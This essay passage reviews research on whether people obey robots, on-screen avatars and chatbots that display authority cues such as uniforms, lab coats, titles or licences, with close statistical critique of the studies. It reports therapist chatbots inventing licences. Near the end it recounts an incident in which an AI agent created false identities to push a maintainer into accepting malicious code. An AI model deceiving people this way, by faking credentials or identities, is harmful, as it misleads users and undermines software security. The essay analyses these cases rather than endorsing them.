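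Isolation may matter most, though it would be harder to test ethically. People still handed over a dime after Bickman's guard had turned the corner, whereas the fraudsters in India keep their victims on camera, sometimes for days. If the uniform were enough, they could save that time by sending payment instructions and calling the next person. They have presumably learned that victims who get an hour off camera tend to ask someone else and then don't pay.

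## Robots that give instructions in public places

People are unlikely to think that a robot holds an official position. If they obey a guard because they believe he has a right to instruct them, dressing a robot as a guard might have no effect. But people also stop at traffic lights because they know the lights belong to a system backed by law, and they could obey a robot for the same reason if they take it for the equipment of a shopping centre or a police force.

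In the field studies below, the share of people who did what a robot asked ranged from about a fifth to four fifths. None of these studies compared the same robot with and without a uniform or badge, so they can't show how much such a symbol increases compliance. The closest comparison was between a plain robot and one with the branding of an invented delivery company. People who were alone were much more likely to open a door for the branded robot.

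### The robot at the exit

Agrawal and Williams's data barely support the claim that people comply more often with a security-guard robot when they find it more human-like, although *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) cites their work as showing this.

On two Sunday afternoons, the researchers parked a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, in front of a main exit of a public building. It stood between people and the button that opened the door, but left enough room to walk round it. In a low voice, it told anyone who approached that the exit was closed and that they should use the other one, 30 metres away.

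In the first version, the robot held a sign saying the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) went to the other door. In the second, it had no sign, but if someone kept coming, it rose and opened its arms, moving faster if the person approached faster. This time 29 of 48 people (60%) complied.

People rated the second version as more aggressive, at 2.35 against 1.73 on a five-point scale. Aggression may have reduced compliance, which was 18 percentage points lower with the second version, but the 95% interval runs from 37 points lower to 1 point higher. The first version also had the sign, and people expect a printed notice at a closed door. The time of day could have mattered too, because the first version always ran before the second.

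The claim about human-likeness comes from a questionnaire about the second version. People who had obeyed the robot rated its human-likeness 2.74 out of 5, and people who had disobeyed rated it 2.55. With 43 answers, the interval for that difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the difference is not evidence of a link in either direction.

The researchers suggest that people obeyed out of trust, partly because those who complied scored higher on a question about safety (2.92 against 2.33). But the researchers defined 5 as "extremely unsafe" and then asked people how safe they felt. Anyone who followed that definition would have given a high score if they were frightened. The higher scores could therefore mean that the people who obeyed felt less safe than the others, which would fit coercion better than trust.

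The study also didn't compare the robot with a human guard or with a sign on a stand. The detour was short, and a large machine was in the way. Some people may have gone to the other door only because it was easier to reach.

### A dormitory door and a box of cookies

For *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories in March 2016, where it asked passers-by to let it in. People had good reason to refuse, because signs at every entrance discouraged residents from letting others in behind them, and less than a week earlier students had received an e-mail about thieves who got in that way.

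In some trials the robot carried a clear box marked with the name of Robot Grub, a delivery company the researchers had made up. The clear box held a large box of cookies from a real local shop. In these trials the robot also said, "I am making a delivery."

| Robot and request | Helped by people alone | Helped by groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
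| Delivery robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Among people who were alone, the disguise raised compliance by 57 percentage points, about as much as the guard's uniform did for the dime request in Bickman's first experiment. After correction for small samples, the increase is 52 points, with an interval of about 25 to 78.

Booth and colleagues attribute the difference to apparent legitimacy, though a delivery firm's name gives a robot little right to be let in. The best human comparison is Bickman's milkman, whose uniform also showed what he was doing. Several people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for. Nobody who met the delivery robot gave that as a reason, and almost everyone who was asked said it was delivering cookies.

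The disguise also combined a company name with visible cookies and a spoken explanation. A plain robot with a box of cookies on top might have worked just as well. Booth's team could have tested this by adding the name and the cookies separately.

Groups were far more likely than individuals to admit the plain robot, which looks odd next to the zoo experiment, where a request had less effect on each member of a larger group. But only one person has to open a door. If each person would do so with a probability of 19%, then a group of average size (about 2.4 people) would let the robot in with a probability of

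$$1-(1-0.19)^{2.4} \approx 0.40$$

The actual rate for groups was 71%, so being in a group probably had some further effect, such as people encouraging each other to treat the robot as entertainment. However, the 19% comes from only 16 people. If the true figure were 30%, the same calculation would give 58%, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and 71%.

In 15 of the 72 trials, someone said the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that people expected somebody else, such as the dormitory's security staff, to deal with the danger. Some of them may instead have thought of bombs only afterwards, when an interviewer asked about their concerns.

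Booth was troubled that only one person had stopped to consider whether the robot was allowed in, according to *Automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). One student asked the robot whether it had "swipe", meaning a card for the door. The robot repeated its request, and the student's group let it in.

For a human comparison, Booth and colleagues cite a report on American airports in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts (95%). The agents may have looked like colleagues, and they did not have to ask a stranger to hold a door. A person with a box of cookies outside the same dormitories would have been a much better comparison.

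Booth's team also describes an experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency. The robot had an illuminated sign reading "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT", and several participants said the sign made it seem more legitimate. Since everybody followed, these comments can't show whether anyone would have stayed behind without the sign.

### Robots that tell people off

Researchers in Japan have tested whether a robot can get people to stop breaking a rule, rather than do the robot a favour such as opening a door. The rule, a shopping centre's ban on using a phone while walking, carries no legal penalty.

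Mizumaru's doctoral thesis, *Study on Design of Robot-Induced Social Interactions* (2023), gives the fullest account of the first experiment, published earlier as *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019). The researchers began by watching one experienced security guard approach 12 volunteers who pretended either to be lost or to be smoking in a no-smoking area. He walked faster towards the smokers, at 1.3 metres per second compared with 1.1, and often cut across at the last moment to appear in front of them. When asked, he said he hadn't been aware of the difference.

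Researchers programmed a wheeled humanoid robot to approach people in either a guard's manner or a friendly one. A hidden operator picked out pedestrians who were looking at their phones, and the robot went up to them, said that using a phone while walking was dangerous and asked them to stop. Of the 13 people who got the guard's approach, 8 (62%) stopped, compared with 2 of the 11 (18%) who got the friendly one.

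After correction for small samples, the gap is 37 percentage points, with an interval of about 3 to 71. Mizumaru reports a p-value of .047, but the difference would not have been significant at the 5% level if one of the eight compliers had kept using the phone. Two people independently judged from the recordings whether each pedestrian had complied. At the level of agreement Mizumaru reports, they probably differed on about three of the 24 cases. The analysis used only one person's judgements, and using the other's could have changed whether the result was significant.

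This experiment is almost the reverse of the uniform experiments, because the robot's appearance stayed the same and only its manner changed. If the result holds up, much of a guard's effectiveness could come from how he walks up to people.

The only comparison with human guards is an estimate from the centre's security staff, who told the researchers that 80% of people obey when a guard tells them off. Guards may remember their successes better than their failures, and 13 people are too few to show that the robot did worse. One pedestrian ignored the robot but had stopped using the phone by the time a member of the research team came over, which is a small hint that the robot might have done worse.

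Schneider, Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of request on a larger sample in *Stop Ignoring Me!* (2022). Over four days, their robot told 160 pedestrians in a shopping centre to stop using their phones, and about half ignored it. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 8 percentage points.

Interviews with 19 of the pedestrians suggested why some had ignored the robot. People feel some discomfort when they do something they know is wrong, and they can reduce it by changing their behaviour or by deciding that the matter is trivial. Some of those who ignored the robot had decided that the matter was trivial. Schneider and colleagues then gave the robot a strategy designed to counter this reaction. In a second round with 167 people, significantly fewer ignored the robot.

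People can dismiss a robot guard more easily than a human one. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) summarises Schneider's finding as showing that people take a robot's reprimand lightly because the technology seems immature. Someone who thinks a robot barely works has little reason to think it has the shopping centre's authority.

### A guard's uniform on a robot

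Edirisinghe's team hoped that a professional image would make people more likely to comply with a robot, citing the finding that people comply more with a uniformed guard. They designed a guard's uniform for a robot, interviewed three human guards about their duties, and copied how a professional shows people to the end of a queue. The robot then managed a queue for ten days at a children's amusement event, where visitors generally complied with its directions and reprimands.

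This is encouraging for the organisers of such events, but it provides almost no evidence about the uniform's effect. The robot had a guard's clothes, duties and manner all at once, and Edirisinghe and colleagues wanted to learn how people would react to it, not what the uniform added. Compliance is also easy to get in a queue, because visitors have come to take part in the event and a robot that shows them where the queue ends saves them trouble.

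Robots of the same model already look alike, so a uniform would mainly show which organisation they belong to. A large logo or the words "Mall Security" might show this as well as a cap and jacket, and perhaps better, since a robot in human clothes can look comical.

A randomised test would be fairly easy. The robot could have a chest screen that switches on just before each approach and shows, at random, "Security", "Cleaning" or nothing. "Cleaning" would correspond to the milkman uniform in Bickman's test. This test would be easier than Bickman's in one respect, because the robot's speed, path and voice would be identical each time, which no human confederate can guarantee. Schneider's team reached about 40 people a day, so testing each of the three versions on 200 people would take about 15 days.

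### Height, rank and the right to punish

Researchers have also varied other features that tend to give people authority. *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) varied a robot's height. Each of 44 students finished a short computer task and waited for course credit. A robot shaped like a service table then rolled in with a tablet that invited the student to answer 300 more questions. The robot was 95 cm tall for half of the students and 132 cm tall, with an extra module, for the other half.

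About the same number of students picked up the tablet in each group (17 of 22 with the short robot and 15 of 22 with the tall one). But students answered an average of 133 questions for the short robot and 81 for the tall one. They could stop after each page of 25 questions, so the difference is about two pages.

Faber and colleagues treat this difference as significant at p = .05, but their test statistic falls just short of the usual threshold. The interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to 105 questions, so the short robot could have had a large advantage or none. The result still counts somewhat against the idea that taller robots get more compliance, as taller people tend to. Students reported more discomfort with the tall robot and more often described the short one as cute or nice, which is closer to referent power than to authority.

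Height may work differently when a person is speaking through the robot. Faber and colleagues cite a study of telepresence robots, which carry a remote operator's voice and image. The operator had less authority when the robot was shorter than the person talking to it. People may respond to a telepresence robot's height as they would to a person's, but judge a robot that resembles a rolling table by whether it makes them nervous.

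Findings conflict on whether telling people that a robot is in charge makes them more likely to follow it. In a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat, people were more willing to follow a robot presented as a peer than one presented as an authority figure. McClurg cites one finding that people were more likely to comply with a robot when they thought it had greater authority than the experimenter, and another that people who worked with both a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority.

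These results may be compatible if people accept a robot's rank when deciding whom to follow but resent a robot that uses its rank to pressure them. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson suggests that men in her study may have felt threatened by a robotic authority figure and wanted to assert their autonomy, though she calls this speculative. The experiments also used different tasks and robots, which alone could explain the conflicting results.

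A human seems to be better than a robot at getting people to follow the same instructions. Discover's *Apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords* (2014) describes an experiment by Cormier and colleagues in which either a 27-year-old man or a 58 cm tall robot, both called Jim, told people to rename hundreds of computer files. According to McClurg, people protested significantly more to the robot. The man was also about three times as tall and presumably much better at answering objections, so the difference may not be due only to the robot being a machine.

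A robot's lack of standing should matter most when it punishes people, because a penalty makes them ask who has the right to impose it. McClurg's paper, which Wagner co-wrote, reports that Jois and Wagner found people less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered, and adds that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish. Edirisinghe and colleagues add that participants liked the punishing robot less and felt less safe around it.

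### Novelty and the people nearby

Most people in these studies had probably never received an instruction from a robot before, and curiosity could have made them more likely to comply. One student let Booth's robot in solely to share a video of it, and some people in Faber's study said they wanted to try something new. In Mizumaru's experiment, all seven people interviewed after the guard-like approach said the robot had impressed or surprised them, and six of them had put their phones away.

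Novelty could also lower compliance, as it seems to have done for students who found the plain robot at the dormitory weird and walked past. As robots become familiar, fewer people will stop to film them, but more will know what they are for. The metal policeman in Coquitlam lost its effect as drivers got used to it. To test whether the same happens with a robot, a shopping centre should measure compliance for several months among people who pass it every day.

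The researchers stayed out of sight during most of the field encounters, but some participants still had reason to think of them. Faber's students had come to a robotics laboratory, and a researcher had told them they might meet robots there. The researcher was in the next room, fetching their credit, when the robot arrived. A student could reasonably have seen the request as the researcher's own, with the robot only delivering it.

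### Who people think is behind the robot

A passer-by in a shopping centre may make the same assumption about the management. If so, people who obey a robot are obeying whoever put it there, and the robot's own status hardly matters. This would explain why people comply with a machine they know has no authority over them.

Booth's interviews are a partial test, because a hidden operator was controlling the robot and some people guessed this. Those people were more likely to talk to the robot (23 of 38) than people who thought it was acting by itself (16 of 49), but they were not significantly more likely to help it. The sample was small, and the operator they had in mind could have been a student playing a prank, who has no more authority than the robot.

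Knowing that an organisation owns the robot may also matter less if people think the robot can't report them. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite a study in which people who felt that a robot was monitoring them thought it was slow and unintelligent, and that they could misbehave without consequences. In another, people felt less guilty about cheating in front of a robot than in front of a human. Both studies suggest that being watched by a robot affects people less than being watched by a guard, even though the robot's camera may record everything.

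An impostor could exploit the assumption that a robot has a respectable owner. A guard's uniform is cheap to rent, but a robot looks like something only an institution would have, so people may be less suspicious of it. Booth's robot had an invented employer and an operator hiding nearby, and 16 of the 21 people who were alone when it approached them as a delivery robot let it into a locked building.

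To test whether the robot's owner matters, researchers could have it tell some pedestrians that it belongs to the shopping centre, others that it belongs to a nearby university, and a third group that a guard is watching through its camera. If only the last message raised compliance, people would be responding to the guard.

### Police robots

A police robot has a real police force behind it, so people may obey it for the same reason drivers slow down for an empty patrol car. McClurg reports that Chinese police have introduced a 275-pound spherical robot that can chase suspects at up to 22 miles per hour. American police have tested a four-legged robot, which McClurg says has shown promise in hostage situations.

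These claims describe what the machines can do, and none gives a compliance rate. An American special weapons team had a robot with a camera and siren for five months and concluded that it was suitable for hostage negotiation. The officers may well be right, but their opinion doesn't show how many people obeyed the robot either.

Traffic robots are even harder to interpret. Vice's *A robot made me do it* quotes a journalist who compared the robot traffic police of Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with automatic toll collectors and supermarket checkouts, which people already obey. The comparison is good because people can obey a toll machine without believing it has authority. They know the road operator will want its money. Similarly, a driver who stops for a robot at a junction may be obeying the traffic law, avoiding a collision or worrying about a camera.

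A city could measure a robot's effect by alternating it with an ordinary traffic light at the same junction and counting violations, as the researchers in Lubbock did with their uniformed figure. It would also need some days with a camera on a plain pole, because if the camera alone reduces violations as much as the robot does, the city could get the same result for less money.

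## Chatbots and avatars presented as professionals

People can reasonably guess that some organisation is responsible for a robot in a shopping centre, but they have no similar evidence about a chatbot. Its maker can easily have it open by introducing itself as a licensed psychologist, whether or not any clinic exists.

In experiments with on-screen health advisers, a white coat slightly improved how people rated the adviser. The same advice got lower ratings when people thought an AI had helped to write it. The results were mixed on what people said they would do. Only one experiment recorded an action, a click on a button, and the label made no clear difference to it. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that falsely claims a licence, which lawmakers have tried to stop.

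### Signs that software can display

Voigt had to visit several second-hand shops to put together a captain's uniform. Software can produce most of the signs of authority below in seconds and combine several in one conversation.

| Sign | How easily software produces it | How the recipient could check it | Closest evidence from human cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title or credentials in text | Trivially, including an invented licence number | Look up the name and number in the licensing body's register | "Dr Smith" on the telephone, the fictitious colonel at West Point |
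| Letterhead and document format | Easily, by copying a genuine letter | Ring the organisation on a number found elsewhere | Formal and informal government letters |
| Account name | Easily, if nobody on the platform has taken the name | Follow a link from the organisation's own website | Phishing messages that seemed to come from a friend |
| Verification badge | With difficulty if the platform checks documents, easily if it sells badges | Find out what the platform checked | Nothing close |
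| Voice | Easily, though imitating a particular person takes a recording | Hang up and ring back | The calls to restaurants, the call in a real doctor's name |
| Uniformed or white-coated figure on video | Easily in a recording, less so in a live call | Contact the office separately | Bickman's guard, the false policemen on video calls in India |

All of these checks rely on information from outside the conversation. A chatbot that has just given a false licence number may well say that the number is genuine. Even a register can mislead, because it confirms that a therapist is licensed but can't show whether an impostor is using that therapist's name and number.

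A verification badge is the only sign in the table that someone other than the sender must issue, and it is only as reliable as the platform's checks.

The nurses, cadets and restaurant managers in the last column all thought they were dealing with a person. The delivery robot at the Harvard dormitories may be a better comparison for someone who knows that "Dr Lee" is a program, because people could see that the robot was a machine.

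### White coats on screen

*Looking the Part* (2018) reports two studies that varied a virtual health counsellor's clothes and the room it appeared in. People rated a counsellor dressed for a health role as more professional, trustworthy and reassuring, and as more persuasive about medical decisions. The clothes had a larger effect than the room. But ratings of persuasiveness are predictions about influence, and people predict influence badly, as Bickman's students did with the guard's uniform.

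The most detailed results come from Japan. In *The Impact of Avatar Appearance on the Persuasiveness of a Short Video*, Tohyama, Momosaki and colleagues (2025) showed 309 adults a two-minute video of an animated figure encouraging them to exercise. The figure was either male or female and wore either a white coat or a hoodie.

People rated the video's persuasiveness at an average of 40.8 with the white coat and 38.5 with the hoodie, on a scale from 9 to 63. The difference of 2.3 points has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 4.6, so the true difference could be close to zero. People also rated the avatar as more acceptable in the white coat (28.3 against 25.3, out of 50).

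The researchers then asked how confident people were that they would exercise when tired, stressed or short of time, or in bad weather. This confidence is closer to what health campaigns are meant to change. The coat made no significant difference to it, with averages of 10.4 and 10.0 on a scale from 4 to 20. A two-minute video may be too short to change anyone's confidence.

Half of the participants regularly watched avatar-based videos or used avatars in games, and only they rated the white coat higher. The overall figures don't show this large split.

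| Rated persuasiveness | White coat | Hoodie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to avatars | 42.0 | 35.4 | 6.6 |
| Not used to avatars | 39.7 | 41.6 | −1.9 |

The gap between those two differences is 8.5 points, with an interval of about 4 to 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance unless the researchers tried many ways of dividing the sample. Tohyama and colleagues suggest that people familiar with avatars pay more attention to how avatars look, but most of the gap comes from a dislike of the hoodie. Compared with the other participants, people used to avatars rated the white coat only 2.3 points higher but the hoodie 6.2 points lower. Perhaps a casually dressed avatar reminded them of entertainment, and they did not want health advice from it. Similarly, the smart outfit in the charity studies may have helped only by avoiding the bad impression made by messy clothes.

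The study is a poor guide to the general public because nearly two thirds of the participants worked in health care or were studying for it. It also relied on people to watch the video at the top of a randomly ordered list, and nothing stopped them from choosing another. The avatar had no name or title, and a coat may count for less on an unnamed cartoon figure than on somebody introduced as a doctor.

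Zalake, Woodward and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Impact of Virtual Human's Appearance on Users' Trust Levels*, compared a virtual human in a lab coat with one in a button-down shirt and found no difference in users' trust or in how long they looked at its face. The study had 12 participants, six in each group. A study of that size can reliably detect only a difference of nearly two standard deviations or more, which is far larger than the effect to expect from a coat, so the result is almost no evidence either way.

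Designers have given some avatars white coats, and sometimes badges. *Key changes to improve social presence of a virtual health assistant* describes focus groups on an assistant that encouraged people to get screened for bowel cancer. Participants thought it more expert after the designers gave it a name badge and a white coat. But the designers also changed its apparent age and the clinic room around it, and any of these changes could have made it seem more expert. One woman didn't need the coat to see the assistant as a professional. She called it "a professional without a suit", apparently before the coat was added.

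### A fellowship or a malpractice suit

People can also learn of an adviser's credentials from the story around him. In *The doctor's digital double* (Dai and MacDorman, 2018), 738 students played a patient who might have diabetes and chose replies to a Dr Richards. He was either an actor on video or a computer-animated copy of the same man with the same recorded voice. Both versions wore a lab coat and a stethoscope, so the experiment cannot show what effect these had.

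At the end of the consultation, a nurse announced either that the American College of Physicians had made Dr Richards a fellow or that a patient had decided to sue him for malpractice. Participants then rated how likely they would be to follow his advice, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.07 higher with the fellowship than with the lawsuit, and 0.45 higher when his bedside manner was good than when it was rude.

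That is a tiny effect for the difference between an honour and a lawsuit. The announcement may have come after participants had already made up their minds about him. They may also have thought that a lawsuit doesn't prove much, especially since a patient in one version of the story boasted about how much money a claim would bring. Politeness raised his perceived *competence* more than the fellowship did (0.38 against 0.11), which is odd if people judge expertise by credentials. But the rude doctor joked about the patient's body turning into a dessert, and few real doctors or chatbots would be so unpleasant. The comparison therefore makes manner look more important than it would be between two ordinary advisers.

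The animated doctor produced slightly higher intentions than the human actor, by 0.08. Dai and MacDorman had expected the reverse, because nearly lifelike figures often strike people as eerie. They think the animation did better because people enjoyed it. The result is only weak evidence that an imperfect figure could pass as a doctor on screen without putting viewers off, because the students knew they were playing a part and did not have diabetes.

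### The same advice from a doctor or an AI

Changing the label on a fixed piece of text is a cleaner experiment than changing a whole figure. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave people four short exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, a fear of open or crowded places, or acid reflux. All participants read the same answers. A third of the participants believed that a doctor had written them, a third that an AI had, and a third that an AI had written them and a doctor had revised them. The third description was roughly true for every participant, because the researchers had drafted the answers with ChatGPT and a doctor had corrected them.

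The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had 1,230 who were representative of the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. In both, people rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI was involved. They rated the answers as equally easy to understand, which suggests the label did not simply lower every rating.

In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if an AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. To put that in a more familiar form, suppose one person from the doctor group and one from the AI group are picked at random. If the effect is $d$ standard deviations and the ratings follow a normal curve, the first is more willing with probability

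$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.22) \approx 0.59$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. Without any effect it would be 0.50. The label therefore mattered, but plenty of people would be more willing to follow the AI than their counterpart would be to follow the doctor.

In the first experiment, people trusted the AI's advice no more when a doctor had revised it than when nobody had. This suggests that merely mentioning doctors may not do much to increase trust in a chatbot that is openly presented as an AI.

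Real doctors can also lose credibility when they use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned AI, even when the AI only did administrative work. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to between 3.15 and 3.32, depending on what the AI was used for.

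These findings don't isolate the effect of the title. Reis and colleagues' second experiment compared "a licensed medical doctor" with "an AI-supported chatbot", so the labels differed both in professional title and in whether the adviser was human. Some of the doctor's advantage may have come from being human. Separating the two effects would require a third adviser, a human with no medical title, whom people might well trust less than a chatbot.

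### A click and an appointment

At the end of their second experiment, Reis and colleagues let people save a link to the fictitious platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Among those who thought doctors ran the platform, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who thought it was an AI and 22.9% of those who thought it was an AI with doctors checking the answers. The difference between the doctor and AI groups is less than one percentage point, with an interval of about −5 to 6 points.

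The size of the sample is probably not the whole explanation. If the label had reduced people's inclination to save the link by 0.31 standard deviations, as it did their willingness to follow the advice, only about 12% of the AI group would have saved it. That drop of 7 points is just outside the interval.

The click more likely measured curiosity, since people can save a link to an AI tool without meaning to take its advice. Reis and colleagues make nearly the same point. Saving the link was real behavior but hardly a measure of compliance, and the study's other measure, which did concern compliance, was only hypothetical.

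A newer experiment also found no drop in stated intentions. In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either breast screening or psychotherapy. It came from a human professional or from a lifelike avatar of the same woman, clearly identified as an AI. On seven-point scales, the women trusted the avatar less (5.08 against 5.73) and thought its message slightly less accurate. The researchers report that the women also found the avatar eerier, but the published averages (4.38 for the avatar and 5.25 for the human) fit that only if a higher score means less eerie.

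Their intention to act was 4.82 with the avatar and 4.72 with the human. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, which rules out a loss as large as the half point or so, on this scale, that Reis and colleagues found for willingness to follow advice. The two studies therefore seem to disagree, and not only because one was small.

I suspect—

though neither experiment tested it—that the explanation lies in the questions. Sartore and Signori asked about booking an appointment, looking for more information and recommending the service. A woman who already thinks she should have a mammogram can book one without trusting whoever reminded her. Someone who follows advice about acid reflux has to rely on the advice itself.

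The human professionals were also called "Dr. Elena Ferrini" and "Dr. Mariasole Conti", while their avatars were called Medai and Luna. The avatars therefore had no title and were not human, yet people's intentions did not fall on average. That average may hide a difference between the two topics, because the effect of the source varied between breast screening and psychotherapy (p = .03). Sartore and Signori also cite a 2026 study of cancer screening in which AI sources lowered people's intentions.

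A health service could settle much of this with an experiment in the reminders it sends to patients. The chatbot would tell every patient that it is an AI, and would call itself either "the clinic's assistant" or "the clinic's virtual nurse", chosen at random. The service would then compare how many patients in each group turned up. If about 20% normally do, reliably detecting a rise to 23% would take roughly 2,900 patients for each version, a large sample for a psychology laboratory but a manageable one for a national screening programme.

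### Chatbots that claim a licence

Some chatbots make stronger claims than "virtual nurse". In April 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that therapist chatbots on Instagram, made by users with Meta's tools, claimed to be licensed and invented credentials to support the claim. That June, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained to federal and state authorities about therapist chatbots from Meta and Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. In August, the Texas attorney general announced an investigation of both companies.

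These reports show that chatbots make such claims, but not how many users believed them or would have behaved differently if the chatbot had described itself only as a good listener.

California responded with a law, AB 489, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state already prohibited people without a licence from using titles and letters that imply one. AB 489 extends those prohibitions to companies that develop or deploy AI systems, and covers both how the systems are advertised and how they work. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each prohibited use is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can enforce the law.

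The law covers terms, letters and phrases. Read literally, it might not cover an avatar that wears a white coat but never mentions a qualification, although the avatar experiments suggest that the coat has at most a small effect. Illinois took a broader approach in August 2025. It banned AI from providing therapy, so what a chatbot calls itself hardly matters under that rule, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

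Enforcement that relies on complaints has an awkward weakness. A user who believes that the chatbot is a therapist has no reason to complain, and a user who sees through it has usually come to less harm. Companies and regulators can look for false claims themselves, by running test conversations that ask the chatbot about its qualifications. But a clean result is less reassuring than it sounds. If $n$ independent tests produce no false claim, the true rate could still be as high as about

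$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% level. After 1,000 clean tests, that is 0.3%. A service with a million such conversations a month could still produce 3,000 false claims in that time.

### Whether people know, and whether they can check

How much software gains from a false title probably depends on whether people know they are dealing with an AI and whether they can verify the position it claims.

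Knowing that "Dr Lee" is a program is nearly enough for a user to work out that it has no medical licence, because licensing bodies license people. But a tax authority or bank can run a genuine chatbot, so a message is not false just because it comes from software. The user has to check who runs the software, for example by starting the conversation from the organisation's own website.

People do not always take in what they are told about a source. At the end of their second experiment, Reis and colleagues asked participants to say who had supposedly written the answers, and about one in ten of those who finished got it wrong. These participants were paid and had read the label minutes earlier, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot for weeks may have seen its only disclosure on the first day. The researchers excluded everyone who got it wrong, which is reasonable for studying the label's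 effect, but the effect is probably smaller among ordinary, less attentive readers.

Sometimes people are not told that they are dealing with an AI. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an AI agent that created false identities during a test in July and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The agent does not seem to have claimed any rank or office, but it may have claimed an occupation. Willison (2026) quotes passages of the technical report that describe the agent's second account as "another human user", while *«Не думав, що ШІ здатен брехати розробникам»* (2026), a Ukrainian news story, says that this account posed as a German engineer.

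The second account offered agreement from an apparent colleague, so the case is closer to the false holes in the simulated knee than to Dr Smith. According to the Ukrainian story, this made the student who had spotted the malicious code doubt his analysis for a while, but he checked again and kept to his conclusion. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that he told Reuters he had taken the agent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me". He did not need to know what he was arguing with because he could inspect the code, just as a nurse can check a dose without knowing who is on the telephone.

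When people cannot inspect the request itself, they have to fall back on how often such claims are true. Let $g$ be the share of messages claiming an office that are genuine, and let $c$ be the share of false ones that a check catches. If genuine messages always pass, the chance that a message which has passed is genuine is

$$\frac{g}{g + (1-g)(1-c)}$$

For Hofling's nurses, $g$, the share of claimed professionals who are genuine, was presumably close to 1. Software makes false claims so easy to produce that $g$ could fall a long way on any channel open to strangers. If it fell to 50%, somebody who trusted every sender would be wrong half the time. With a check that catches nine impostors in ten, the chance that a sender who passed was genuine would rise to about 91%. If $g$ fell to 10%, the same check would raise that chance to only about 53%.

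A check of that quality would then be little better than chance. People would need one that almost never fails, such as ending the conversation and calling the office on a number they already had.
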